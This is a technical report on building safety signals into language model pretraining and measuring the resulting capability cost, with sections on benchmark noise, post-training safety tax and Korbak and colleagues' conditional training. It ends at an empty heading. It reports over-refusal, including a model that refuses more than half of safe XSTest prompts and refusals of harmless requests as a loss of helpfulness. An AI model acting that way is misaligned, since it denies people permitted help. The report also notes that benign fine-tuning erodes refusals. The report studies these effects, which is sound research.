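# Building safety into language model pretraining, and what it costs in general capability

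## Training stages, kinds of safety signal, and how capability cost is measured

Safety pretraining uses the first and largest stage of a language model's training to give it information about which text is desirable. Most developers instead train a model on web pages, books and code, including harmful text, and only then teach it to refuse harmful requests. That later training can make the model worse at tasks unrelated to safety. The literature calls this loss an alignment tax or safety tax; this report calls it capability cost. Starting earlier might avoid the loss, or might only shift it to where it is harder to detect. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how training proceeds and how much benchmark scores vary by chance.

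### How a language model learns

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every position it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and pretraining nudges its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text of $T$ tokens, the quantity to bring down is the cross-entropy loss:

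$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

If a model gives the true next token a probability of 0.5, its loss at that position is 0.69; at a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. The formula has no term for whether the text is good, so predicting a token in a fraudster's script counts as much as predicting one in a chemistry textbook.

Midtraining is a short late stretch of pretraining on selected, higher-quality text. The term has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes, and *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a separate stage that connects pretraining to post-training. The difference matters little, because the model is normally still trained to predict the next token. In a typical case, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used 500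 billion tokens of general web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining with a refreshed learning rate, longer documents and some multiple-choice questions. These stages produce a base model, which continues text fluently but has had no training in how to behave as an assistant.

Post-training usually applies three methods in sequence. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example conversations. The loss is cross-entropy, as in pretraining, but only the assistant's tokens count towards it. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) gives a training recipe of this kind for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. Preference optimisation, most commonly direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program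 assigns them rewards, and training makes high-reward answers more probable, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Conventional safety training uses all three methods, for instance by including refusals in the example conversations or preference pairs in which the refusal is the better answer.

Initial pretraining makes up most of a model's training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose developers published every stage. For the 32-billion-parameter version, it reports 5.5 trillion tokens of initial pretraining and 100 billion in each of two parallel midtraining runs. Producing the base model took about 47 days, including one and a half days of midtraining. Post-training took about nine days, including repeated runs to find good settings.

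### Why start early

The usual measure of safety in this field is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge (generally another language model) marks the model's response as unsafe. The rate depends on the judge and the requests, so rates from different papers are rarely directly comparable.

Refusals learned in post-training can weaken under benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless data, such as a company might do to adapt a model to its own work. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two models became substantially less safe after fine-tuning on school mathematics. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that attack success rates rose from near 0% to as much as 85.7% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. They argue that post-training leaves the model's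 representations of harmful content in place and changes only the late step that routes them to a refusal. If that is right, it makes sense to try building safety into pretraining, when those representations form, but whether it would hold up better needs a separate test.

### Four kinds of safety signal

A safety signal is any information the model receives during pretraining about how desirable a text is. The simplest kind is a label in the text itself. In conditional training, a developer scores each passage and inserts a control token, a special token that marks the passage as good, bad or potentially unsafe. The model then trains as usual and learns what text looks like under each label. Whoever runs the model later can use the "good" label to ask for text of that kind. The harmful text stays in the corpus, so in principle the model loses none of the knowledge in it.

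A developer can also leave the text alone and change the objective. A classifier or reward model gives each text $x$ a preference score, and the score sets a weight $w(x)$ on that text's share of the loss:

$$L_w = -\sum_{x} w(x)\,\log p(x)$$

Weighting text by its safety score gives higher-scoring text more influence on the parameter updates. A weight of zero has the same effect as deleting the text, so training on safe-only data, a corpus with all the harmful pages removed, is the extreme case of this approach. Removing those pages can directly reduce capability, because the model can't learn facts that appeared only there.

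Rephrasing uses another language model to rewrite a harmful page, aiming to keep the information and explain the harm. In *Safety Pretraining*, for example, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) turned a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation between a parent and a child about racism. How much knowledge survives depends on the rewriting model, which may drop details or make everything sound alike.

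The remaining option is to add documents that are missing from the web data, such as dialogues in which someone declines a harmful request, moral lessons, or stories about AI systems that behave well. These can be a small share of the training data (about 1% of tokens for Tice and colleagues), so they displace little ordinary text, but the developer has to guess in advance which behaviours need examples. In practice, projects combine these approaches, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a given gain or loss.

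### What "capability cost" can mean

Most papers mean lower scores on standard benchmarks, and the same few benchmarks recur:

- MMLU: four-option exam questions from school, university and professional subjects.
- ARC: school science questions, mostly with four options, in an easy set and a "Challenge" set.
- PIQA: a choice between two ways of doing an everyday physical task.
- CommonsenseQA: five-option questions about ordinary life.
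- GSM8K: school mathematics problems in words, which the model must work out and answer with a number.
- TriviaQA: trivia questions without options.

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is a different loss from a drop in benchmark scores. A model that will not explain how to kill a frozen computer process is less useful, but its MMLU score may be unchanged. Maini and colleagues report no loss on standard benchmarks but a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal. A paper that measures only one of the two can accurately report no loss even if the other got worse.

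Safety training can make a model's output less varied by concentrating probability on a few stock phrasings, so that twenty requests for a story return nearly the same story. Accuracy benchmarks usually score one answer per question, so a model can lose much of its range without scoring lower. To detect the change, researchers have to sample many answers to the same prompt and count how many differ meaningfully, or measure how spread out the next-token probabilities are.

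The last meaning is extra computation, which two rules of thumb can estimate. Running a model of $N$ parameters over $D$ tokens takes about $2ND$ arithmetic operations, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about $6ND$. Both rules come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They omit some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which matters little unless the context is long relative to the width of the network. That paper also excludes the vocabulary tables from $N$, whereas other work counts every parameter, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out.

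The rules fit the training runs by Tice and colleagues quite well. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, so $6ND$ is about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations per run. They report that each run took roughly 20,000 H100 hours, which implies about a third of the chip's peak speed, a normal figure for a training run.

By the same arithmetic, a safety signal can require a lot of computation before training begins. Maini and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model to score pretraining text for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Scoring a token takes about 14 billion operations, while training the small model on it takes about 10 billion. Scoring therefore takes more computation per token than training, although other developers can reuse the scores, and a small classifier would need far less computation. By contrast, adding 1% more documents adds about 1% to the training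 computation, plus the work of writing them. Methods that search through several continuations while the model is in use add computation to every answer.

### Reading a small benchmark difference

Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones, and the score as an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool. For a proportion $p$ on $n$ questions the standard error is

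$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

and the 95% interval is 1.96 times that, or about 3.1 points either way. For the difference between two such models, measured independently, the squared errors add. The standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ to 2.2 points, and the interval to about 4.4.

If a control model scores 50% on a thousand-question test and a safety-pretrained model scores 47%, the result is compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of 7 points. A method that truly lowers accuracy by 2 points would produce a statistically significant drop on such a test in only about one comparison in seven. A finding of "no significant degradation" on a test of this size is therefore weak evidence that a method preserves capability.

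Comparing the two models question by question gives a narrower interval, since a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. If the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the difference shrinks back to about 3.1 points. That seems roughly typical. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that the variance of the difference is usually close to the variance of a single model's score. But this method needs each model's results on individual questions, so a reader with only two published percentages has to use the wider interval.

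All of this treats the two models as fixed. But training the same model again with a different random seed, which sets the starting parameters and often the order of the data, changes its scores. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each, differing only in their starting parameters. The table shows their results, with all figures except the number of questions in percentage points.

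| Benchmark | Questions | Chance score | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds | 95% sampling interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 25 | 25.9 | 0.57 | ±0.72 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 25 | 39.7 | 0.80 | ±2.74 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 50 | 76.9 | 0.41 | ±1.99 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0 | 4.1 | 0.41 | ±0.87 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 0 | 42.7 | 0.45 | ±0.83 |

The seed column is arguably more relevant to pretraining experiments, because the question is usually whether a change to the data had an effect beyond that of a new seed. On ARC Challenge, a standard deviation of 0.80 means that two runs of the same recipe can differ by about 2.2 points by chance. CommonsenseQA is not in the table, but *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) gives a standard deviation of 0.9 points for it across three versions of a 1.6-billion-parameter model. Those versions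 differed only in the last tenth of their training data, so full retraining would probably produce a larger spread.

Run-to-run variation depends a good deal on the setting. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy varied greatly between seeds for models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, even with the data in a fixed order. In a fine-tuning project, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) put the variation between training runs at roughly twice the sampling error. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) studied fifty runs of small models and found mostly consistent behaviour with a few outliers, so a result from a single run may be unrepresentative.

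Averages over many benchmarks vary less between runs than scores on a single benchmark. Three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. A one-point drop in an average over ten tasks can therefore be stronger evidence of lost capability than a two-point drop on one of them. However, an average can hide a loss on a single skill.

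Few teams can afford to pretrain a model ten times to see how much its benchmark scores vary between seeds, but they can estimate that variation from a single run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that the variation in a benchmark's score across a run's last checkpoints closely tracks the variation between seeds. Their 1-billion-parameter models' scores on ARC Challenge varied within a range of 1.7 points over the final 30 checkpoints.

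Multiple-choice scores also have a floor. Blind guessing earns 25% on four-option questions and 20% on five-option ones. A model already at that level can't be expected to score lower, so an unchanged score is no evidence about capability cost. The 25.9% in the MMLU row above, measured after 210 billion tokens, is guessing. When Madaan and colleagues had the same models pick the most probable answer text instead of the letter A, B, C or D, the average rose to 37.5%. The models had some knowledge that the letter format did not detect, so that format could not have detected its loss either.

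When a benchmark score is close to what guessing would achieve, a drop of a few points can be a large share of the model's measured ability. An ARC Challenge score of 39.7% is 14.7 points above the 25% expected from guessing, so a 2-point drop removes about a seventh of that margin. On GSM8K, where the floor is zero, a model that solves 4.1% of the problems would lose only 4.1 points if it could no longer do any arithmetic.

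## What safety training after pretraining costs

By published estimates, a model that learns safety only in post-training may gain slightly in general capability, stay the same, or lose up to about half its score on reasoning tests. The studies differ in their models, data and strength of training. Some of the best-known figures also cover post-training as a whole, so they can't isolate the effect of the safety data.

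### Early measurements

OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. In RLHF, people rank a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their rankings, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that RLHF lowered scores on several public benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test that often requires counting or arithmetic, the 175-billion-parameter model fell from 27.5 to 13.1 when its prompt contained no worked examples. Mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning raised the DROP score only to 15.2. The mixture more than recovered the loss on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely ending for a passage. GPT-3 scored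 78.1, RLHF alone scored 74.3, and RLHF with the mixture scored 80.7.

InstructGPT's gain in safety was modest. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, but had no such advantage when the prompt didn't. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) points out that OpenAI had not included any training aimed at harmlessness. InstructGPT's capability losses are therefore a cost of training on human preferences in general.

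Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to be both helpful and harmless, then measured their average accuracy on seven benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and TriviaQA. Small models lost a lot of accuracy. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when the prompt contained only the question, and stayed level when it also contained worked examples. Worked examples show a base model what form an answer should take, so the improvement without them probably reflects better instruction-following more than new knowledge.

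Bai and colleagues warned that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. That warning also applies to the pretraining experiments by Maini and colleagues and by Tice and colleagues, which all used models with fewer than 7 billion parameters. At those sizes, safety post-training may appear to reduce general capability more than it would in a large model.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured the loss of general capability at different stages of training. They tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on conversations and then trained it on a public dataset of helpful and harmless answers. In each round, the model wrote several answers to a prompt, and they trained it on the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension declined steadily, while common-sense question answering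 improved before it declined. The size of the loss therefore depends on when training stops, and a single before-and-after comparison measures it at only one stopping point. Every remedy they tried, including penalties for drifting from the original model, also gave up some reward. Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave the best trade-off between reward and capability.

### Reasoning models

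Larger losses appeared in 2025 in models that write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started mainly from s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training an ordinary 32-billion-parameter assistant on worked reasoning. That training had also made the model much less safe. They then fine-tuned it for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every harmful question is followed by the same one-sentence thought ("I should not answer this question!") and a refusal. In SafeChain, the model first reasons at length about the request.

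The reasoning tests were AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four options) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). Another model judged the safety of answers to 1,000 harmful prompts. All figures are percentages.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
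| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Safety training with DirectRefusal nearly eliminated the model's harmful answers, but left it worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. On GPQA, where guessing scores 25%, the model's margin over chance fell by more than two-thirds.

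The evidence for a loss with SafeChain is weaker. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the 10-point drop is three problems. The GPQA percentages are consistent with a set of 198 questions, for which the 95% interval on the difference between two models is about 10 points either way, wider than the 7-point drop. Only the MATH500 drop of 4.2 points exceeds its interval, which is 3.8 points either way. All three scores fell, so some real loss is likely, but its size is uncertain. The SafeChain paper had reported improved reasoning on some tests.

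DirectRefusal lowered the GPQA scores of two other reasoning models built on the same assistant, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO32B, by about 15 points each. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by only 1 point, perhaps because a closely related model had written the SafeChain examples, but the share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. SafeChain lowered LIMO32B's score by 8 points and did not make it safer, with harmful answers at 29.5% before training and 30.5% after.

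Huang and colleagues did not train the same models on 1,000 harmless examples in the same format as a control, so nobody can tell how much of the loss came from the safety content and how much from five passes over a small, repetitive dataset. *SAVeR²* (2026) also attributes the whole loss to safety, since it defines safety tax as any drop in reasoning score between the model before and after safety training. The one-sentence thoughts in DirectRefusal could teach a model to stop thinking early, but their brevity is unlikely to explain the whole loss, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better trade-off.

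### A recent measurement on Qwen3.5

In *SafeRI*, Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026) report the largest losses on a recent model. Their method, also called SafeRI, switches on a small set of extra safety weights only when an answer starts to become unsafe. To show its advantage, they compared it with DPO on four models that accept images as well as text. They drew the training data from SPA-VL, a public set of safer and less safe answers to questions about images. The general score below averages three tests of image understanding, and the safety score averages five benchmarks, where higher is safer.

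| Model | General, before | General, after DPO | Safety, before | Safety, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 61.05 | 40.30 | 86.54 | 83.18 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 66.32 | 48.54 | 87.57 | 84.17 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67.85 | 44.95 | 86.56 | 88.85 |
| Llama3.2-Vision-11B | 59.45 | 45.81 | 83.49 | 86.74 |

After DPO, Qwen3.5-9B gained 2.3 points of safety but lost 22.9 points of general capability, and the two smallest models got worse on both. The 22.9-point loss is too large to be noise, but it's a poor estimate of how much capability models must lose in safety post-training. Ma and colleagues chose DPO as a baseline for their own method and give no training settings for it, so a badly tuned run could explain much of the loss. The models had already had safety training, which left little safety to gain, and the general tests are all multimodal, so they may not reflect changes in text reasoning.

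Another baseline in the same paper suggests that the drop in general score under DPO was avoidable. When Ma and colleagues left SafeRI's extra safety weights on all the time, Qwen3.5-9B reached a higher safety score than with DPO (89.41), and its general score fell about a third as much, to 60.44. SafeRI itself scored 88.88 on safety and 67.64 on general tasks.

### Confidence and calibration

Accuracy can stay almost unchanged while a model becomes much worse at judging how likely it is to be right. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts $n$ answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

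$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\right|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared seven base models from the Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 families with the instruction-tuned versions that their developers released. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, accuracy changed by between −2.6 and +3.0 points. Calibration error rose in every model, from at most 0.07 to at least 0.33. Gemma-3-12B went from 0.02 to 0.53 while its accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%. On GPQA, the average confidence of the Gemma models rose from around 40% to over 90% with no comparable gain in accuracy.

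This loss comes from each developer's entire post-training, of which safety data is only a part, and that training also brought large gains. Gemma-3-12B's score on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark rose from 16.3% to 55.8%. Its safety score on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, rose from 43.2 to 86.4, while its score on a test of hazardous knowledge barely moved (56.2 to 56.4), so the model became less toxic but kept its hazardous knowledge. Averaging the base and tuned weights recovered some calibration, but even an average that gave the tuned model 90% of the weight scored only 58.2 on ToxiGen.

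Pretraining with control tokens or added documents still uses the ordinary next-token objective. That objective rewards accurate probabilities, so there is no obvious reason these methods would harm calibration. But the model would still be instruction-tuned afterwards, and Hu and colleagues' results suggest that most of the damage to calibration could happen then.

### Why capability falls

Lin and colleagues attribute the loss to forgetting. Post-training changes the same parameters that store earlier abilities, and it includes little or no general text to preserve those abilities. They tried replaying some of the pretraining data, but this did worse than weight averaging on two of three benchmarks. Even with four times as much replayed text as RLHF data, the replay covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining corpus. If forgetting is the main cause, building safety into pretraining has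 a clear advantage, because the model learns safety alongside everything else. However, later training on ordinary tasks could then make the model forget what it learned about safety.

Another explanation is that the objectives themselves conflict. Bai and colleagues found that a preference model that had learned mainly to judge helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, gives this idea a mathematical form. At one layer of the network, a vector represents the text so far. Suppose that moving this vector along a unit vector $v$ makes the model safer, and moving it along a unit vector $c$ makes the model better at some task. Training shifts the vector by $\delta$, whose length cannot exceed a budget $B$. The changes in safety and capability are

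$$\Delta_S = v\cdot\delta, \qquad \Delta_C = c\cdot\delta$$

and, if $\alpha$ is the angle between $v$ and $c$, the most safety available for a given change in capability is

$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}$$

If the angle is 120°, using the whole budget on safety raises safety by $B$ and lowers capability by $B/2$. A shift at right angles to $c$ leaves capability unchanged and still raises safety by $B\sin 120°$, or about $0.87B$. In this model, a developer who accepts a 13% smaller safety gain avoids the entire capability loss. At 90°, a push towards safety doesn't affect capability, and at smaller angles it raises capability, which would fit the gains in Bai and colleagues' larger models.

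Young defines the alignment tax rate as $\tau = \lVert P_C v\rVert^2$, the squared length of the part of $v$ that lies in the space spanned by all the capability directions. With a single capability, this is $\cos^2\alpha$. Squaring removes the sign, so 60° and 120° both give a rate of 0.25, although maximizing safety raises capability at 60° and lowers it at 120°. A high rate means safety and capability can't move independently, but it doesn't mean safety training will make the model less capable, even though Young describes a rate of 1 that way.

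Part of the rate comes from packing many unrelated features into too few dimensions, and that part should shrink as models get wider. Young expects the rest to remain, because some skills overlap in the data. For example, writing persuasively and writing manipulatively both require a model of the reader's beliefs. Starting safety training earlier would not remove that overlap unless the safety signal changed the data enough to separate the two skills. All of this is theory without measurements. It also describes small shifts around an existing model, whereas pretraining creates the directions.

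A model can also score lower because it has become too quick to refuse. XSTest, one of Ma and colleagues' safety benchmarks, mixes 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous with 200 unsafe ones. With the extra safety weights always on, Qwen3.5-2B scored 100% on three tests of harmful requests, but its XSTest score fell from 87.8% to 69.3%. If all its XSTest errors were refusals of safe prompts, it refused more than half of the safe prompts. Better examples of harmless requests may be enough to fix this, since the model could still have the underlying ability.

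### Recipes with almost no loss

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" cause. Bai and colleagues' large models are a counterexample, at least on the benchmarks they used, and newer methods cause almost no loss. Young cites a method by Niu and colleagues that restricts safety updates to directions with little effect on general capability. The loss was less than 1% on most benchmarks, with exceptions in mathematics and coding. Young also cites Mou and colleagues, who trained a small set of added weights and kept the loss within 1%. The survey notes that mitigation usually leaves a slight loss, but a loss of that size is hard to tell from zero on a test of a thousand questions.

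The collapse under DirectRefusal shows how much damage a crude recipe can do, so beating it is weak evidence for a method. The right comparison for safety pretraining is the best available post-training, which may lower capability scores by only a point or less.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair test, like the one Korbak and colleagues attempted on a small model in 2023, would start both models from the same base corpus. This is difficult when the safety signal changes the text, because rewriting harmful pages can also make them clearer, and clearer text may raise benchmark scores by itself. The control model would therefore need equally clear pages without the safety content. Both models would then need the same ordinary instruction tuning.

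The comparison should also match total computation, including the computation used to score and rewrite text. Post-training can take relatively little. Ouyang and colleagues put their final reinforcement learning run at less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. Scoring a corpus, however, can take more computation than training a small model on it. If post-training for safety takes less computation than building safety into pretraining, the post-trained model should get the difference as extra pretraining, which would probably make it more capable.

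The level of safety reached probably matters most when comparing safety pretraining with post-training. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the same model lost 7 points of reasoning when harmful answers fell to 30.8%, and 31 points when they fell to 0.8%. A safety-pretrained model that still answered 30% of harmful requests could lose far less capability than a post-trained model that answered 1%, simply because it was less safe. Researchers could train each kind of model at several strengths, plot general capability against attack success rate, and compare the two curves at the same attack success rate. They would also have to match over-refusal, since a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

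## Human preference scores in the pretraining of a small model

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, ran the first systematic test of safety signals in pretraining. For each of three goals, they trained the same small network from scratch with ordinary next-token prediction and with five objectives that also used an automatic preference score. Of these, conditional training performed best overall. It cut toxic output by more than a factor of ten with almost no loss on language benchmarks, but it did worse than ordinary training at writing code.

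### Three goals and their scorers

Every run used the design of GPT-2-small, a 124-million-parameter model from OpenAI, and 3.32 billion tokens, roughly the amount of text that makes the best use of computation at that size. Each goal had its own scorer:

- Non-toxic text. Detoxify, a classifier for online comments, gives each sentence a probability of being toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion.
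- No personal data. Scrubadub, a detection program, looks for e-mail addresses, phone numbers, card numbers and the like, and also for names of people, places and organisations. The score is the number of items per character.
- Python code that follows PEP8, the language's official style guide. A style checker counts violations per character, line by line.

The text for the first two goals came from the Pile, a large public corpus, and the code came from GitHub. Detoxify is about as large as the language model, so by the rules of thumb given earlier, scoring the corpus for toxicity took about a third as much computation as training on it.

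The scorer for personal data is crude. It counts a sentence that mentions Napoleon or Paris as a leak, so a model can score well by avoiding names, which would make it worse at answering questions about history. PEP8 compliance has little to do with safety, but it can be scored precisely, and capability is easy to test by checking whether the program runs correctly. For all three goals, Korbak and colleagues evaluated the finished models with the same scorers they had used in training, so the results show how well each model met its scorer's criteria, including any blind spots.

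### What each objective does with a bad sentence

Take a document of three sentences, with invented toxicity scores in brackets:

1. The council met on Tuesday. (0.0003)
2. Only an idiot would vote for that road. (0.9)
3. The motion passed by seven votes to four. (0.0003)

Let $s_1,\dots,s_n$ be the sentences of a document $x$, or its lines if it is code. The reward $R(s_i)$ is the negative of the score, so the insult has a reward of −0.9 and no reward can exceed 0. Training maximizes each objective $J$.

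Ordinary pretraining raises the log-probability of the text:

$$J_{\text{ordinary}}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(s_i\mid s_{<i})$$

where $s_{<i}$ stands for everything before sentence $i$. This is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed and without the averaging, so the insult counts as much, token for token, as the sentences around it.

Filtering keeps a document only if its average reward is above a threshold $t$:

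$$J_{\text{filter}}(x)=\begin{cases}\log p(x) & \text{if } \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R(s_i)>t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The example has an average toxicity of 0.30, which exceeds the limit of 0.00078 used in the toxicity runs, so the whole document is removed, including its harmless sentences. Training then repeats the remaining documents until it has used as many tokens as the other runs.

Conditional training puts a control token $c_i$ in front of every sentence, "good" if the reward is at least $t$ and "bad" if it is lower:

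$$J_{\text{cond}}(x)=\log p(c_1,s_1,c_2,s_2,\dots,c_n,s_n)$$

The example gets the labels good, bad, good, and the insult stays in the text. The limit for toxicity was 0.00056, so a sentence with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being toxic counted as bad. For personal data and PEP8 the limit was zero, so a single name or misplaced space was enough for a bad label. To generate text, the researchers prompted the model with the "good" label and, for toxicity and personal data, set the probability of any further labels to zero.

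Unlikelihood training treats good sentences as usual but lowers the probability of every token in a bad one:

$$J_{\text{unlike}}(x)=\sum_{R(s_i)>t}\log p(s_i\mid s_{<i})+\alpha\sum_{R(s_i)\le t}\sum_{j}\log\bigl(1-p(x_{i,j}\mid x_{<i,j})\bigr)$$

Here $x_{i,j}$ is token $j$ of sentence $i$, $x_{<i,j}$ is all the text before it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.01, that token contributes −0.01 to the objective. At a probability of 0.5 it contributes −0.69, so the penalty grows as the model becomes more likely to produce the insult. The same penalty applies to "would", "for" and the other harmless words in the sentence.

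Reward-weighted regression weights each sentence by an exponential of its reward:

$$J_{\text{RWR}}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{R(s_i)/\beta}\,\log p(s_i\mid s_{<i})$$

As $\beta$ grows, the weights go from sharply different to nearly equal. The toxicity runs used a $\beta$ of 1, which gives the clean sentences a weight of almost exactly 1 and the insult a weight of 0.41. Since toxicity cannot exceed 1, no sentence could have a weight below 0.37. The personal-data runs used a $\beta$ of 10. A 50-character sentence with one e-mail address has a reward of −0.02 and so a weight of 0.998, almost the same as in ordinary training.

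Advantage-weighted regression compares the reward with what the network expected. A small extra output on the network, the value function $V$, predicts the sentence's reward at every token, and the advantage $A_{i,j}=R(s_i)-V_{i,j}$ replaces the reward in the exponent:

$$J_{\text{AWR}}(x)=\alpha\sum_{i,j} e^{A_{i,j}/\beta}\,\log p(x_{i,j}\mid x_{<i,j})-(1-\alpha)\sum_{i,j}\bigl(V_{i,j}-R(s_i)\bigr)^2$$

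In this formula, $\alpha$ sets the balance between predicting text and predicting rewards. Suppose that $V$ is −0.1 at the start of the insulting sentence. The advantage is then −0.8, and with $\beta=1$, as in the toxicity runs, the token's weight is 0.45. Once "idiot" has appeared, $V$ might drop to −0.85, and the remaining tokens get a weight of 0.95. The objective therefore mainly downweights the tokens that come before the insult is obvious.

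These settings make the two weighted regressions much gentler than the other methods. Korbak and colleagues tried several settings and chose these by comparing the resulting models' undesirable output and general capability, so a harsher weighting may have done too much damage.

### Where conditional training came from

Korbak and colleagues trace conditional training to earlier work on controllable text generation, including Ficler and Goldberg in 2017 and Keskar and colleagues' CTRL model in 2019, where a label at the head of a document described some property of the text, such as its style. The decision transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a similar idea in reinforcement learning. It learns from recorded sequences of rewards, situations and actions, both good and bad. The user then specifies a high reward, and the network predicts the action that would usually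 go with it. In conditional training, a "good" label in front of a sentence plays the same role as the high reward.

Unlike CTRL, Korbak and colleagues labeled each sentence instead of each document, which they found worked substantially better. This complicates their comparison with filtering, which acts on whole documents. Korbak calls this an "unfortunate mismatch" in a footnote to *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024), the doctoral thesis that includes this work. Some of the advantage of conditional training could come from the finer labels and not from keeping the bad text.

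Korbak also gives a reason to expect little loss of capability. Conditional training approximates a probability distribution that follows from Bayes' rule:

$$p(x\mid \text{good})=\frac{p(x)\,p(\text{good}\mid x)}{p(\text{good})}$$

The factor $p(x)$ is how common a text is in the corpus, and $p(\text{good}\mid x)$ comes from the scorer. Suppose half of all sentences count as good. Conditioning on the "good" label then doubles the probability of each good sentence, reduces the probability of the rest to zero, and leaves the odds between any two good sentences unchanged. A perfectly trained model would therefore lose no information about acceptable text. But a 124-million-parameter model is far from perfect, and it has to represent both good and bad text with the same few parameters.

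The researchers' blog post, also called *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), argues that the method is less likely than reinforcement learning to exploit flaws in the scorer. Every sentence past the threshold gets the same label, so training doesn't push the model towards ever higher scores. That seems right, but if the scorer misses a bigoted sentence that is polite and correctly spelled, the sentence gets the "good" label and the model learns to produce more like it.

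### How much undesirable text remained

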